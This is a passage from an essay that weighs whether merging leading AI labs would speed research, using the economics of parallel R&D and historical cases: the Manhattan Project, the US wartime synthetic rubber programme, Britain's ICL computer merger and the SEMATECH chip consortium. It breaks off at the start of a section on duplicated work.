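With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost is

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88

The same method gives the other figures.

| Prototypes at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

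Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one. Adding more saves further time but costs the Air Force more. Three prototypes are best if it values each month saved at $1 million, and five are best if it values each month at $5 million.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. With up to three tries, this costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Working in parallel still makes sense for someone in a hurry, and the Manhattan Project's leaders were in a hurry because they feared Germany would get the bomb first.

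RAND researchers also concluded that the benefit of extra approaches falls quickly after three or four, so four well-chosen teams might be enough for a merged AI project. But a field needs far more approaches when each one is unlikely to succeed than when it is choosing between a few strong candidates. In one of Scherer's examples, each trial has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth 25 times the cost of a trial every year. If all the trials have to start together, the most profitable plan is to run 108 of them.

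Nelson's condition that prototypes be cheap holds for much of AI research. A lab can try a new training method on a small model for a tiny fraction of the cost of a flagship run, so a merged project could afford many small trials. It could afford far fewer trials of ideas that work only at large scale.

### Four approaches and four teams

If four independent approaches each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76% (1 − 0.7^4). A merged project that pursues only two of them has a 51% chance. It can put twice the resources into each, but to get back to 76% it would have to raise each one's chance from 30% to 51%, so doubling the effort on one approach has to help as much as trying a second, independent approach.

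The 76% is too high if the approaches tend to fail together. For example, all four might rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each approach has a 60% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none works. Each approach still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4) = 49%

Scherer points out that approaches inside one organisation can be correlated like this, because the organisation may favour the same broad technical ideas in all of them. He doesn't measure how common this is. Approaches at separate AI companies are correlated too, since the companies hire each other's staff and read the same papers, and rival labs sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time. So a merger would reduce variety only to the extent that it made the teams more alike than they already are.

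A similar calculation works for speed. Let each of four teams make discoveries at random, at an average rate *h*. If they work on different things, they reach a first discovery at the rate

h + h + h + h = 4h

Suppose four independent teams would each take an average of four years to make a discovery. If they work separately, the first team to succeed will take one year on average. If they merge into one team with a square-root parallelisation penalty, they will make discoveries at only twice one team's rate, so the average wait will be two years.

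The merged project can avoid this loss by keeping four separate teams, which brings the rate back to 4h. It can gain if it removes real duplication. Suppose the four teams form two pairs, and both teams in each pair run exactly the same experiments. Their rate of reaching a first discovery is only 2h, and a manager who gave all four teams different work would double it.

The effect of merging also depends on what causes the penalty. If researchers slow each other down because they share managers, code and a queue for chips, merging makes the problem worse. If they slow down because good ideas are running out, or because they repeat work without knowing it, then separate companies have the same problem, and the four together were progressing at less than 4h even before a merger.

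The time to a first discovery is also a poor measure when progress depends on many discoveries. Over a period in which each separate team makes four discoveries on average, the four teams would make 16 in total and the merged team would make eight. If the separate teams keep everything secret, each can use only its own discoveries, and the luckiest team will have about six, fewer than the merged team's eight. If every discovery spreads immediately, each separate team can use all 16.

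### Who decides which ideas to try

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, examines how an organisation's structure affects its choices. It compares independent decision-makers, any of whom can approve an idea, with a hierarchy in which every level must approve it.

Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. With two separate companies, an idea goes ahead if either approves it, so 96% of good ideas (1 − 0.2²) and 51% of bad ones (1 − 0.7²) go ahead. With two levels of management in one company, both have to approve, so 64% of good ideas (0.8²) and 9% of bad ones (0.3²) go ahead.

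Independent companies thus pursue more good ideas and waste more money on bad ones. Which effect matters more depends on how much a mistake would waste. It makes sense to let anyone approve a cheap experiment, but a second approval may well be worthwhile for a flagship training run that takes a large share of all the chips. A merged project could use both rules by letting teams control small budgets themselves and applying a stricter process to large runs.

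Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, ask why one organisation can't do everything that a group of firms can do, and coordinate where that helps. They find conditions under which an organisation with more layers of management pursues fewer projects. This need not slow progress, because in their model an organisation that gets better at picking good projects always has a higher chance that at least one succeeds, even if it runs fewer of them. Someone who thinks the best lab's managers are very good at choosing research therefore has some reason to worry less about the variety lost in a merger.

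Competition also affects the number of projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, give conditions under which an industry does the same amount of research however many firms it has, because each firm can run several projects. In their winner-takes-all setting, a firm gains nothing from a success if a rival also succeeds. This describes AI poorly, because a company that comes second with a good method can still use it to keep its customers. Farrell and colleagues show that the result does not hold in such cases. In one of their examples, the number of projects rises until there are four firms and then falls. Even so, splitting the industry raises average production costs, because the firms with the better process make only part of the output, whereas a merged firm would use that process for all of it.

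Letina's *The road not taken* finds that a merger reduces both the variety of projects and the duplication of research. If that holds for AI labs, people who expect a merger to reduce duplication and people who expect it to reduce variety are both right, and they disagree about which effect is larger.

Organisations with a single owner sometimes keep several approaches going. Scherer's examples include the chemical company DuPont, which made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took five of them further. The US military paid for two full-scale prototypes before choosing the design that became the F-22 fighter. But RAND's economists developed their theory while criticising the Air Force for centralising its research too much, and Google, which merged its two main AI labs in 2023, was late to concentrate on coding models. A merged project could keep parallel teams, but its leaders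 would have to protect them deliberately, including from people who sincerely think a rival team is wasting chips.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Groves had a fixed goal of building an atomic bomb. Physicists already knew that splitting uranium releases enormous energy and that a chain reaction was possible in principle, although much of the engineering was guesswork. Anyone could see whether a bomb had worked, and one working design was enough to end the search.

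AI research has no such finishing point, because a second or third improvement in methods is usually still useful after the first. Scherer shows that parallel work is worth more when additional successes have value. A merged project that shut down three of its teams as soon as a fourth succeeded would save chips but lose whatever the other three would have found.

Groves's rule of building both would also be harder to copy. He could order another plant and let the government pay, while a merged AI project would have to take chips from something else. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP, whereas AI capital spending in 2026 is already about 3%. Unlike Groves, AI researchers can often get experimental results in days, so they can drop a bad approach before spending much on it.

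Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a government could have spent 40% of its GDP on a crash programme in nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet broken the problem down into parts that engineers could work on. By 1942, engineers had such parts to work on. In Levin and Maas's terms, the problem's "surface area" had grown, which meant that more people could usefully work on it at once.

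They suggest several signs that AGI has reached this stage. Researchers would be able to list the remaining sub-problems and estimate how much performance improves with more compute, data and other resources. Progress would depend more on things money can buy, such as chips, than on rare insights. Researchers would have several ways around each obstacle and get test results quickly. Outsiders could also watch what the labs and governments do, because a lab that suddenly raises far more money has probably found a use for it.

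In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI was probably not ready for a crash programme, partly because no lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. Labs have since raised and spent far more, and larger training runs have kept producing more capable models. AI now looks much more ready by these measures, though nobody has a complete list of what remains to be solved.

Governments can misjudge this. Levin and Maas mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, in which the US military research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing something like AGI. It started far too early. People who cite the Manhattan Project as a model for AI are choosing a programme they already know succeeded. The historian Adam Tooze similarly argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people tend to choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings.

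A merger would also be much smaller than a crash programme, which Levin and Maas take to mean a project with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones. Pooling the five American labs would give the merged project only about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. The Manhattan Project took over the work of small research groups, not large rivals already close to a bomb, and gave them factories, staff and nearly unlimited money. Most of its speed therefore came from resources that a merger of AI labs would not provide.

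## The US synthetic rubber programme: rival firms' research pooled by the state

During the Second World War the US government spent about as much on synthetic rubber as on the atomic bomb. The rubber programme is in one way closer than the bomb project to a merger of AI labs, because it required established rivals to share what they knew. It also lasted more than a decade, long enough to compare its record in production with its record in research.

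### The emergency

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon held nearly all the rubber plantations of South-East Asia. The US lost 97% of its natural rubber supply, according to *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025). It had used about 781,000 long tons in 1941 (a long ton is slightly more than a metric ton). Its stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 long tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate. In September, President Roosevelt's Rubber Survey Committee called for nationwide petrol rationing and a 35 mph speed limit to make tyres last longer.

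Chemists already knew how to make a substitute. The German company I.G. Farben had developed Buna S, a rubber made by linking butadiene and styrene molecules into long chains. Germany was using about 50,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year by 1941. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to Buna S through a patent deal with I.G. Farben, but nobody in the US was making butadiene commercially.

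The US could have started earlier. In November 1940 defence officials proposed plants for 100,000 tons a year. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, thought this too expensive and cancelled the programme in February 1941. He later allowed a smaller one, but when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had begun building a butadiene plant. Field holds Jones responsible for much of the delay. Because the whole industry relied on a single funder, a sceptical official there could delay every firm.

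### What the companies shared

Twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard Oil and the four biggest tyre companies (Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber) agreed to exchange patents and technical information. PSLC, a teaching centre for polymer science, describes this as the first time so many American companies had agreed to share trade secrets. Other companies joined later. Each let the government's Rubber Reserve Company and the other members use its patents on Buna-type rubber without paying royalties.

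*Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee on patents, credits the agreements with letting companies take over complicated plants quickly, without first negotiating with every patent holder.

The companies and the government also agreed on a common recipe of about three parts butadiene to one part styrene. They called the product GR-S, for "government rubber-styrene". Fifteen plants had to make rubber to uniform specifications, according to NIST's *Launching the Synthetic Rubber Industry*. The programme had 51 plants in all, including those that made ingredients and other types of rubber, and they cost about $700 million to build. The government owned the plants and paid private companies their costs plus a fixed fee to run them.

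Sharing worked less well for the ingredients, butadiene and styrene. A company that wanted a rival's data had to ask a technical adviser for it, and could only do so if it already knew the data existed. One man was the adviser for all the agreements, while also working part-time as director of a research institute and as Rubber Reserve's technical consultant.

The payments discouraged sharing too. The government paid butadiene makers a royalty of an eighth of a cent per pound, which they had to divide with the owners of any patented processes they used. For a plant making 80,000 long tons a year, the royalty came to

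80,000 × 2,240 × $0.00125 = $224,000

A company using its own process could keep this money. If it switched to a rival's better process, it risked losing part of the royalty and saved nothing, because the government paid the costs.

### From 4,000 tons to 750,000

PSLC gives these figures for GR-S.

| Year | Output (long tons) | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 |
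| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

In 1945 the plants made almost as much GR-S as the country's total use of natural rubber in 1941. Solo is less impressed, because in 1943, the year the Rubber Survey Committee had expected to be critical, the programme produced about 40% of the 450,000 tons the committee had wanted. By then the Allies had put off invading France until 1944, which gave the programme another year.

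Much of the shortfall came from relying on unfamiliar ways of making butadiene. Standard Oil had designed the programme around petroleum, which suited an oil company hoping to sell its by-products after the war. Farm-state senators and other outsiders wanted to make butadiene from alcohol, a simpler process that other countries had already used. Between March and May 1942 officials raised the planned output of alcohol-based rubber from 40,000 to 220,000 tons a year.

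That decision saved the programme. Alcohol supplied more than four-fifths of the butadiene in 1943, and the alcohol plants eventually ran at up to twice their rated capacity. The biggest petroleum plants opened only in 1944, partly because they competed with aviation fuel for materials and workers. Field doubts that the Allies could have invaded France even in June 1944 without the alcohol plants. As with the bomb, pursuing a second route helped, but this time the people running the programme had to be pushed into it. They had few technical experts of their own and relied on the companies whose plans they were supposed to judge.

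Butyl, a newer rubber that Standard Oil invented in 1937, did much worse than GR-S. The committee wanted 60,000 tons of it in 1943 but got only 1,373. Standard had to redesign the process after opening its first unit, and did not settle on a satisfactory version until June 1944.

It is hard to say how much of the growth in GR-S production came from sharing. The government also paid for the plants, bought their output and gave them priority for scarce equipment, any of which could have sped up a programme in which the companies worked separately. But patent disputes would probably have slowed such a programme, and the agreements removed most of them.

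Shared research also solved some practical problems. Eleven university groups joined the programme in 1942. Researchers found that they could prevent gels, which made the rubber hard to process, by stopping the reaction when 72% of the ingredients had combined and adding a chemical to control the length of the polymer chains. Researchers at the University of Illinois traced unpredictable delays in the reaction to differences in the soap used to make the rubber. Every plant could use these results, and no operator had much to gain from keeping them secret.

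### Research after the war

The government kept most of the plants after the war because it could not find suitable buyers. Congress ended the GR-S information exchange in 1946. Rubber Reserve then tried to recreate it through research contracts, which gave companies money and required them to share their results with the other operators. By 1949 every company running a GR-S plant had a contract that covered its work on general-purpose rubber, including work it paid for itself.

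The government spent $40.9 million on rubber research between the start of the programme and mid-1952. Companies received $24.4 million of this, universities $12.9 million, and other institutions and individuals the rest.

The main aim was a complete substitute for natural rubber. GR-S heated up too much when it flexed, so manufacturers still needed natural rubber for heavy-duty tyres. According to Wilson (1945), *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs to the War Production Board*, the tyre industry took about 90% of the natural rubber available during the war, largely because of aircraft and big trucks.

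Solo concluded that the subsidised research produced no major advance. He found that nearly all the important improvements came from four companies that had no research contracts at the time: Phillips Petroleum, General Tire, Dow Chemical and Polymer Corporation, a Canadian company that was state-owned but run for profit.

The first big improvement was "cold rubber", a tougher GR-S made at a lower temperature. Goodrich had patented a complete process before the war and put its patents into the pool. The programme decided against using it during the war because refrigeration equipment was scarce and tyre makers didn't want another change. After the war Goodrich did nothing with it. Its research chiefs told Solo they had no interest in improving GR-S, since their contract would have stopped them from exploiting the results. Phillips, which wanted to enter the rubber business, picked up German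 research on the same idea and got the process working at pilot scale. The government adopted the method in 1949. With cold rubber and better carbon black (a powder that strengthens rubber), tyre treads lasted an estimated 10–30% longer than natural rubber ones.

The second was oil-extended rubber, which replaced some of the expensive ingredients with cheap oil and cut the cost of materials by perhaps 20%. Emmett Pfau, a chemist at Goodrich, worked out the idea and got good results in the laboratory. Goodrich's managers turned it down, so he took it to General Tire. General would have had to disclose the process if it had used it in the government plants it ran, so in 1951 it introduced the rubber with Polymer in Canada instead.

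A full substitute for natural rubber came in 1955. Six months after the government sold its plants to private companies, Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone each announced that it had made a material very similar to natural rubber. All three had held government research contracts for years, but Solo found no sign that the programme had assigned them this work. The Justice Department sued Goodrich, arguing that the company's contract entitled buyers of the plants to use the discovery for free.

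### How strong is the evidence against pooling?

The outsiders did better than the insiders, but they might have done so anyway, because companies chose whether to sign contracts and those with promising ideas had more reason to stay out. Pfau's move is stronger evidence that the contracts mattered, because the same chemist had the same idea at both companies and only the one without a contract developed it. Goodrich also blamed its contract for its neglect of cold rubber, although its managers had an interest in doing so.

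Solo also says that Phillips and General produced nothing else significant after they accepted contracts. This is weaker evidence, because the two companies joined only a few years before he wrote and major advances are rare. He doesn't estimate how many advances competing companies would have made with the same $40.9 million.

Morris's *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* (2017), a history of the research from 1942 to 1956, similarly considers the effort ultimately a failure and concludes that vigorous competition is the best way to stimulate innovation. More admiring accounts mostly praise the wartime cooperation, which is compatible with Solo's criticism of the later research. For example, ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) quotes a writer whose book was for the American Chemical Society's Rubber Division, and who doubts that even our grandchildren will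 see such a collaboration again.

Compulsory sharing spreads existing methods quickly, but it reduces a company's reward for developing new ones. Suppose an improvement costs $3 million to develop and would save each of five companies $1 million. It is worth developing because the total saving is $5 million. But if the developer has to share the improvement for free, the developer saves only $1 million and loses $2 million. If the developer can keep it secret, it may also win enough customers from its rivals to recover the cost, but the other four companies don't benefit until they copy the improvement or find it themselves.

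The rubber companies had even less incentive to improve the government plants. The government covered their costs and paid a fixed fee, so a cheaper process would have earned them nothing. They also hoped to buy the plants one day, which gave them a reason to save their best ideas for later.

A full merger would remove part of this problem. In the example, a single company that owned all five businesses would spend the $3 million and collect the whole $5 million. The rubber programme had no such owner, since the companies remained rivals with their own shareholders. Solo partly blames the programme's failure on weak leadership by committees of the companies and universities that received the research money. He thinks government research can work under a capable director whose career depends on the results, and gives atomic weapons as an example.

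The case therefore counts most against making AI labs share their methods while they remain separate companies. If the labs in Aschenbrenner's suggested joint venture expected to compete again later, they would have reason to share methods that their rivals were about to discover anyway and hold back those that would still give them an advantage when the project ended.

### Scaling up and discovering

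The programme was good at scaling up a known method. GR-S had a settled recipe, and Germany had shown that the product worked. Each new plant could copy what the others had learned. Butyl had no such head start. The research contracts failed to produce the substitute for natural rubber that the government most wanted.

Pooling AI labs' existing methods is more like building GR-S plants, since engineers can adopt what another lab has already shown to work. But the rubber programme's success at copying plants is weak evidence of how fast a merged project would find new methods.

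In rubber, though, companies willing to develop an idea were often scarcer than ideas. Goodrich had both cold rubber and oil extension in its laboratories but left other companies to develop them. Pfau could take his idea to General Tire because General was a separate company with something to gain from it. An AI researcher whose managers reject an idea can now try a rival lab, but if all the leading labs merged, there might be no comparable place to go.

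## International Computers Limited: a government-backed merger of incompatible machines

The American rubber companies shared patents but remained rivals. Britain's two main computer makers went further in 1968 and merged into International Computers Limited (ICL), with government encouragement and money. Their machines couldn't run each other's programs, so ICL decided to replace both product lines with a new one. It delivered the first of the new computers more than six years after the merger.

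The historian Martin Campbell-Kelly tells the story in *ICL Company Research and Development, Part 2* (1988) and *Part 3* (1989), which ICL published in its own technical journal. He greatly admires the new design but is blunt about the delays.

### Why the government wanted one company

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. IBM spent about $500 million on the research and development. International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) responded that September with the 1900 series, which cost about $56 million to develop. English Electric followed a year later with System 4.

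Harold Wilson's Labour government, elected in October 1964, feared that American competition would soon wipe out the British computer industry. Wilson told his technology minister, Frank Cousins, that he had about a month to save it. The government wanted a national computer company partly for national pride and self-sufficiency in defence, according to Campbell-Kelly's *ICL and the American Challenge* (1993).

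Cousins failed to persuade the two companies to combine. The ministry then asked an accountant, John Pears, to investigate, and in September 1966 he advised against a merger. The two ranges were incompatible, and both companies had gone too far with them to stop. But Tony Benn, who had replaced Cousins that July, was determined to merge the companies. In April 1967 he offered them a grant of about £25 million towards a new range to replace the existing two.

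Benn's case, recorded in Hansard (1968), the official report of Parliament, resembles the case for merging AI labs. He wanted to stop the companies duplicating research, and he thought they were too small to compete separately with American firms that could spread their costs over a huge home market. David Price, a Conservative MP, supported a merger in principle but doubted that even a merged company could survive on the British market alone, so he wanted it to find a European partner.

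The grant shrank during the negotiations. Plessey, a telecommunications company with plenty of cash, asked to join, and the Treasury then decided that £25 million or more of public money was politically unacceptable. According to Hansard, Benn announced the following shareholdings in March 1968.

| Shareholder | Stake | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| ICT's shareholders | 53.5% | ICT |
| English Electric | 18% | Its computer business |
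| Plessey | 18% | £18 million |
| Government | 10.5% | £3.5 million for shares, plus a £13.5 million research grant |

### Two ranges that could not share programs

A computer runs a program as a series of numbers, each standing for an instruction such as "add" or "fetch this item from memory". The 1900 series and System 4 used different codes for these instructions, so a program prepared for one could not run on the other.

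The 1900 and System 4 also stored data differently. The 1900 used six bits (zeros or ones) for each character, which allows 64 characters, and System 4 used eight, which allows 256. Even a list of names and addresses needed converting. ICL had also inherited a third range from Elliott Automation. Buckle (1978), who helped design the replacement, writes in *The ICL 2900 Series* that the three ranges were incompatible "in almost every respect".

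ICL could not easily drop one range, because its customers had invested in programs that ran only on their existing machines. Customers who had to rewrite those programs might also consider IBM's computers. *ICT/ICL 1900 in the Market* (Our Computer Heritage, 2004) estimates that ICT had sold about 650 of the earliest 1900 models. System 4 had fewer buyers, but they included the Post Office, the electricity boards and several universities. Benn promised that ICL would keep making and servicing both ranges.

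The merger therefore depended on whether a new range could run programs from both old ones and still be competitive. In July 1967 technical staff from the two companies met secretly in a London hotel for three days to consider this. They saw no obvious reason it would be impossible and thought the chances were good, but they could not yet estimate how much performance they would have to sacrifice. But when Benn described their findings to Parliament a year later, he said the new machines would be able to take on work from both ranges "without difficulty".

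### Choosing a replacement

In January 1969 ICL set up a planning organisation of about 60 people, divided into small teams. Several groups of engineers were already attached to particular designs, and the company hoped a formal comparison would keep the decision from becoming a fight between them.

Seven teams each studied a different option. One looked at modernising the 1900 series, which would have been cheap, but few people thought such an old design could last beyond the mid-1970s. Another looked at continuing with System 4. It already had eight-bit characters and handled many users at once better than IBM's machines did, and the English Electric staff strongly supported it. But English Electric had based System 4 on the American company RCA's range, which copied IBM's instruction codes. ICL did not want to follow IBM, and ICT had turned down the same RCA range in 1964 partly for that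 reason.

Four more teams studied other existing designs. The seventh team could combine the best ideas from anywhere, and in May 1969 the board chose that team's proposal, called the "synthetic option".

The comparison was reasonably quick, and Buckle recalls that the teams borrowed freely from each other. Campbell-Kelly calls the resulting design "masterly". It was also the most disruptive choice, because both sets of customers would have to move to unfamiliar machines and ICL would have to write new operating systems.

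Rejecting System 4 looks worse in hindsight, because Amdahl and other companies did very well from 1975 by selling machines that ran IBM's software. But Amdahl had better chips than IBM, and ICL didn't. ICL had also expected access to RCA's next range if it continued with System 4, but RCA stopped making computers in 1971.

### The new range arrives late

ICL called the new computers the 2900 series. It planned to launch the largest models first, so that customers would keep buying the smaller old machines in the meantime.

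| Model | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2970 and 2980 (large) | Announce in October 1973, deliver in mid-1974 | Announced October 1974, delivered December 1974 and June 1975 |
| 2960 (medium) | Announce in spring 1975 | Announced March 1976 |
| 2950 (medium) | Announce in spring 1975 | Announced November 1977, delivered June 1978 |
| 2940 | Announce in 1976 | Cancelled |
| 2930 (small) | Announce in 1977 | Cancelled |

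ICL's first problem was money. It expected to spend about £90 million on research and development in its first five years, which had to cover both improving the old ranges and developing the new one. It looked for a foreign partner to share the cost and negotiated with CII in France and Control Data in the US, but the talks failed. During the talks, ICL repeatedly changed its specifications to suit the potential partners, which almost stopped development in 1970.

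A recession then hit the computer industry. In the first half of 1971 ICL laid off more than 3,000 workers and cut its research, and it later replaced its top managers. The new Conservative government had promised not to rescue struggling companies. State payments to ICL fell from £4.35 million in 1968–69 to a low of £2.25 million in 1971–72, around the time ICL most needed the support (Hansard, 1974).

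The government changed its mind in 1972 and lent ICL £14.2 million, but it also wanted the company to explore a merger with an American or European manufacturer. This took up much of the managers' time for another year and led to no merger. In July 1973 ministers agreed to raise the loan to £40 million. ICL had to repay it only out of profits above a certain level, and it repaid nothing because its profits never reached that level.

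Once the funding was settled, software became the main difficulty. Over six years, ICL spent £56 million, or 35% of its research and development budget, on software for the new range, mostly on operating systems. The whole budget was therefore about £160 million, nearly 12 times the original government grant.

ICL's operating system for large 1900s, GEORGE 3, was fairly reliable and well liked, but the new machines couldn't use it. Its replacement, VME/B, was slow and full of bugs when it came out. ICL lost orders, and had to give some customers extra hardware or support before their systems would pass acceptance tests. Fixing VME/B took resources away from VME/K, the operating system for medium-sized machines, which at first gave less than half the performance of IBM's equivalent. In late 1975 ICL also decided to redesign the smaller processors around newer chips, which delayed them further.

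### What happened to the old machines

ICL could have made the change much easier for its customers by releasing the 1900 emulator it had built, which let the new machines run 1900 programs unchanged. It kept the emulator for internal use because it wanted to sell the 2900 as a new design rather than a faster 1900.

ICL finally released emulators for both old ranges in April 1977. The emulators stopped some customers from leaving, and some kept running their old programs this way indefinitely. But ICL now had to support four operating systems instead of two.

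ICL had already used the same idea successfully in a small computer, the 2903, announced in 1973. The 2903 had a new processor that followed the 1900's instructions, so ICL could reuse 1900 software with little rewriting. ICL sold about 2,600 in five years, and the revenue helped pay for the 2900 series. Campbell-Kelly thinks the new range might have had far fewer problems if ICL had applied this approach more widely.

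New and rebuilt 1900 series equipment was still bringing in £70 million a year in 1977, according to *ICL 1900*, a guide to the range.

Another deal suggests that overlapping products caused much of the trouble. In 1976 ICL bought the international division of Singer Business Machines, which made small business computers and shop terminals that filled gaps in ICL's range. ICL absorbed the division in about six months and doubled its revenue from small business systems.

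Leading AI labs overlap much as ICT and English Electric did, selling similar models to similar customers. Those customers are less tied to one supplier than the computer companies' customers were, since they can give most models instructions in ordinary language. A merged project could also keep the old models running while it built a new one. Its internal software would be harder to combine, because each lab has built its training code around its own chips and methods. However, rewriting such code now takes much less work with AI coding agents. Judging by the 2903, a merged project would probably do better to adapt one lab's working system first and postpone a completely new one.

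### The rescue, and the case for the merger

By 1978 ICL considered itself about three years behind IBM in important parts of its processor technology. The next year IBM launched medium-sized machines that offered four times as much performance for the money as the ones they replaced. By early 1981 ICL was forecasting a £50 million loss for the year. Its banks lent it £270 million, and the government guaranteed £200 million of this on condition that ICL accept new managers.

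The new managers found that large computers took two-thirds of the research and development budget but brought in only a third of the revenue. They dropped VME/K, arranged to use chips from Fujitsu in Japan, and moved money into smaller machines. ICL repaid the loans and returned to profit, but cut its workforce from 33,000 in 1980 to about 20,000 in 1985. STC, a British telecommunications company, bought ICL in 1984.

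Defenders of the merger usually argue that the separate companies would have failed sooner. That is easy to believe of English Electric, which had lost heavily on System 4 and wanted to get out of business computers. RCA's exit would also have left it without the partner whose designs it relied on. Even General Electric, a much richer American company, gave up on computers in 1970.

ICT was in better shape. It was making a profit by 1966, and the 1900 series was selling well. But it had needed a £5 million state loan in 1965 to keep developing that range, and it would have had to fund a successor. Stoneman (1975), in *Merger and Technological Progressiveness*, argues that the government was unlikely to have paid for several British companies to develop new ranges. ICT might still have managed without a merger if it had been the only company the government backed, and it would have had only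 one set of customers to move to a new range.

Stoneman also tried to measure whether the merger helped. He used IBM's machines from 1960 to 1975 to work out how price depended on memory and speed. In his equation, doubling the memory raises the price by 63%, and making the machine faster by halving its basic cycle time raises it by 31%. He then compared the actual prices of 65 British machines with what IBM would have charged for similar ones.

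British computers had roughly kept pace with American ones, but he found no strong evidence that the mergers had changed their relative position. A few of his calculations showed signs of an improvement under ICL. However, his data end in 1975, when ICL had only just started delivering the 2900 series, and they leave out software quality, ICL's worst problem. ICL is also a single case, so it cannot show what mergers usually do.

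### Where the time went

Before the launch, the biggest delays came from money and management. The search for a partner took up most of 1970, and the cuts of 1971 and the wait for government funding slowed work until mid-1973. The Spectator's *I.C.L* (1972) argued that ICL had never lacked money, only a leader like IBM's Thomas Watson. The budget figures make the claim about money hard to accept, but managers did choose to redesign everything at once when they knew funds were tight.

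Software and commitments to customers account for more of the later delay. ICL postponed the launch by a year to reduce the risk of failure. It worried mainly about the new operating system and the tools for moving customers to the new machines. The 2960 then came out another year late, mainly because of software. The 2950 was more than two and a half years late, partly because of the change of chips.

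ICT would probably have faced much of this without a merger, because it needed a new range anyway and would have struggled to pay for it. The merger added a second group of customers whose programs ICL had to protect. It also made it harder to choose either existing design, because each came from one of the merging companies.

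## SEMATECH: what rival US chipmakers gained from shared research

In 1987 fourteen American companies set up SEMATECH, a joint organisation for research on chip manufacturing, and went on competing in everything else. This was much more limited than the merger behind ICL, in which two companies combined their whole computer businesses. Economists have estimated how much SEMATECH's members saved, which helps to test the claim that AI labs waste resources by duplicating each other's work.

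### Why rivals agreed to cooperate

Japan overtook the US as the world's leading chip producer in 1985. American companies still designed good chips, but Japanese companies were much better at making them. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that Japanese factories got about 98% of their silicon wafers through the production line, against 80–90% in American factories. He said they also produced two or three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment.

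The Defense Department did not want to rely on foreign suppliers for the chips in its weapons, so it agreed to pay up to $100 million a year, about half of SEMATECH's budget. The members, which included Intel, IBM, AT&T and Texas Instruments, paid the rest. Each contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

The members also lent most of the staff. In March 1991, 212 of the 336 managers and technical staff in SEMATECH's operating divisions were on loan, typically for two years. That figure comes from *Federal Research* (1991), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. GAO interviewed executives from seven members, and five of them thought the loans were the best way to bring new technology back to their companies.

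Moore said that fear of antitrust cases had kept chipmakers from discussing their work with each other, except at certain conferences. Congress had relaxed the rules for joint research in 1984. Even so, the panel's moderator, Clark McFadden, doubted that the companies would have formed SEMATECH without the government. The government's involvement made most of them feel they had to join.

### What the members kept to themselves

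SEMATECH's shared research excluded chip design. Its rules barred it from selling chips, and it did not limit what members researched on their own. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) describes companies that paid for common projects while trying to stop their internal research from leaking to one another. They shared what GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) calls "precompetitive" information, a loose term for general knowledge about processes and equipment.

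Once the members started talking to each other, many found that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems. Moore said that their internal research became more efficient as a result, with less duplication and fewer unproductive lines of research.

If AI labs are also guarding similar secrets, a merger would save them future effort but give each lab few methods it didn't already have.

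### From a shared factory to better machines

SEMATECH originally planned to develop manufacturing methods in its own factory. Its goal for 1989 was to show it could make two kinds of memory chip at factory scale, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989). IBM and AT&T were to provide the chip technology, and SEMATECH expected to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house.

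This went badly. Members disagreed about what the factory was for, because some had joined to get the next generation of technology and others to do joint research on manufacturing. At first SEMATECH had no full-time leader. It also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a production line at full volume.

Meanwhile, the American companies that made chipmaking equipment were in trouble. GAO's *Federal Research* (1990) reports that by 1989 four of the top five firms in that industry were Japanese. An internal SEMATECH study that year found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH decided to concentrate on helping those suppliers. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, mainly contracts to improve existing machines or develop new ones. It reduced its work on manufacturing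 processes and dropped testing and packaging.

Rivals could work together more easily on equipment because a more reliable machine helped every member that bought it, and none of them had to reveal exactly how it made its chips. SEMATECH also developed common methods for testing machines, so members didn't each have to develop their own. Its members had about 80% of US chipmaking capacity, which gave suppliers good reason to adopt its standards.

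The economist David Mowery, who wrote a 1994 study of SEMATECH's design with Peter Grindley and Brian Silverman, stressed at the symposium that the consortium's ability to change was important. But SEMATECH took time to find the right role. An executive at one member company told GAO that it had spent its first year defining its programme, its second setting up the organisation and its third developing the programme. His company expected to start using many of the results in the fourth year. That was slow for an organisation that didn't have to merge its members' products, code or management.

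### How much duplicated work disappeared

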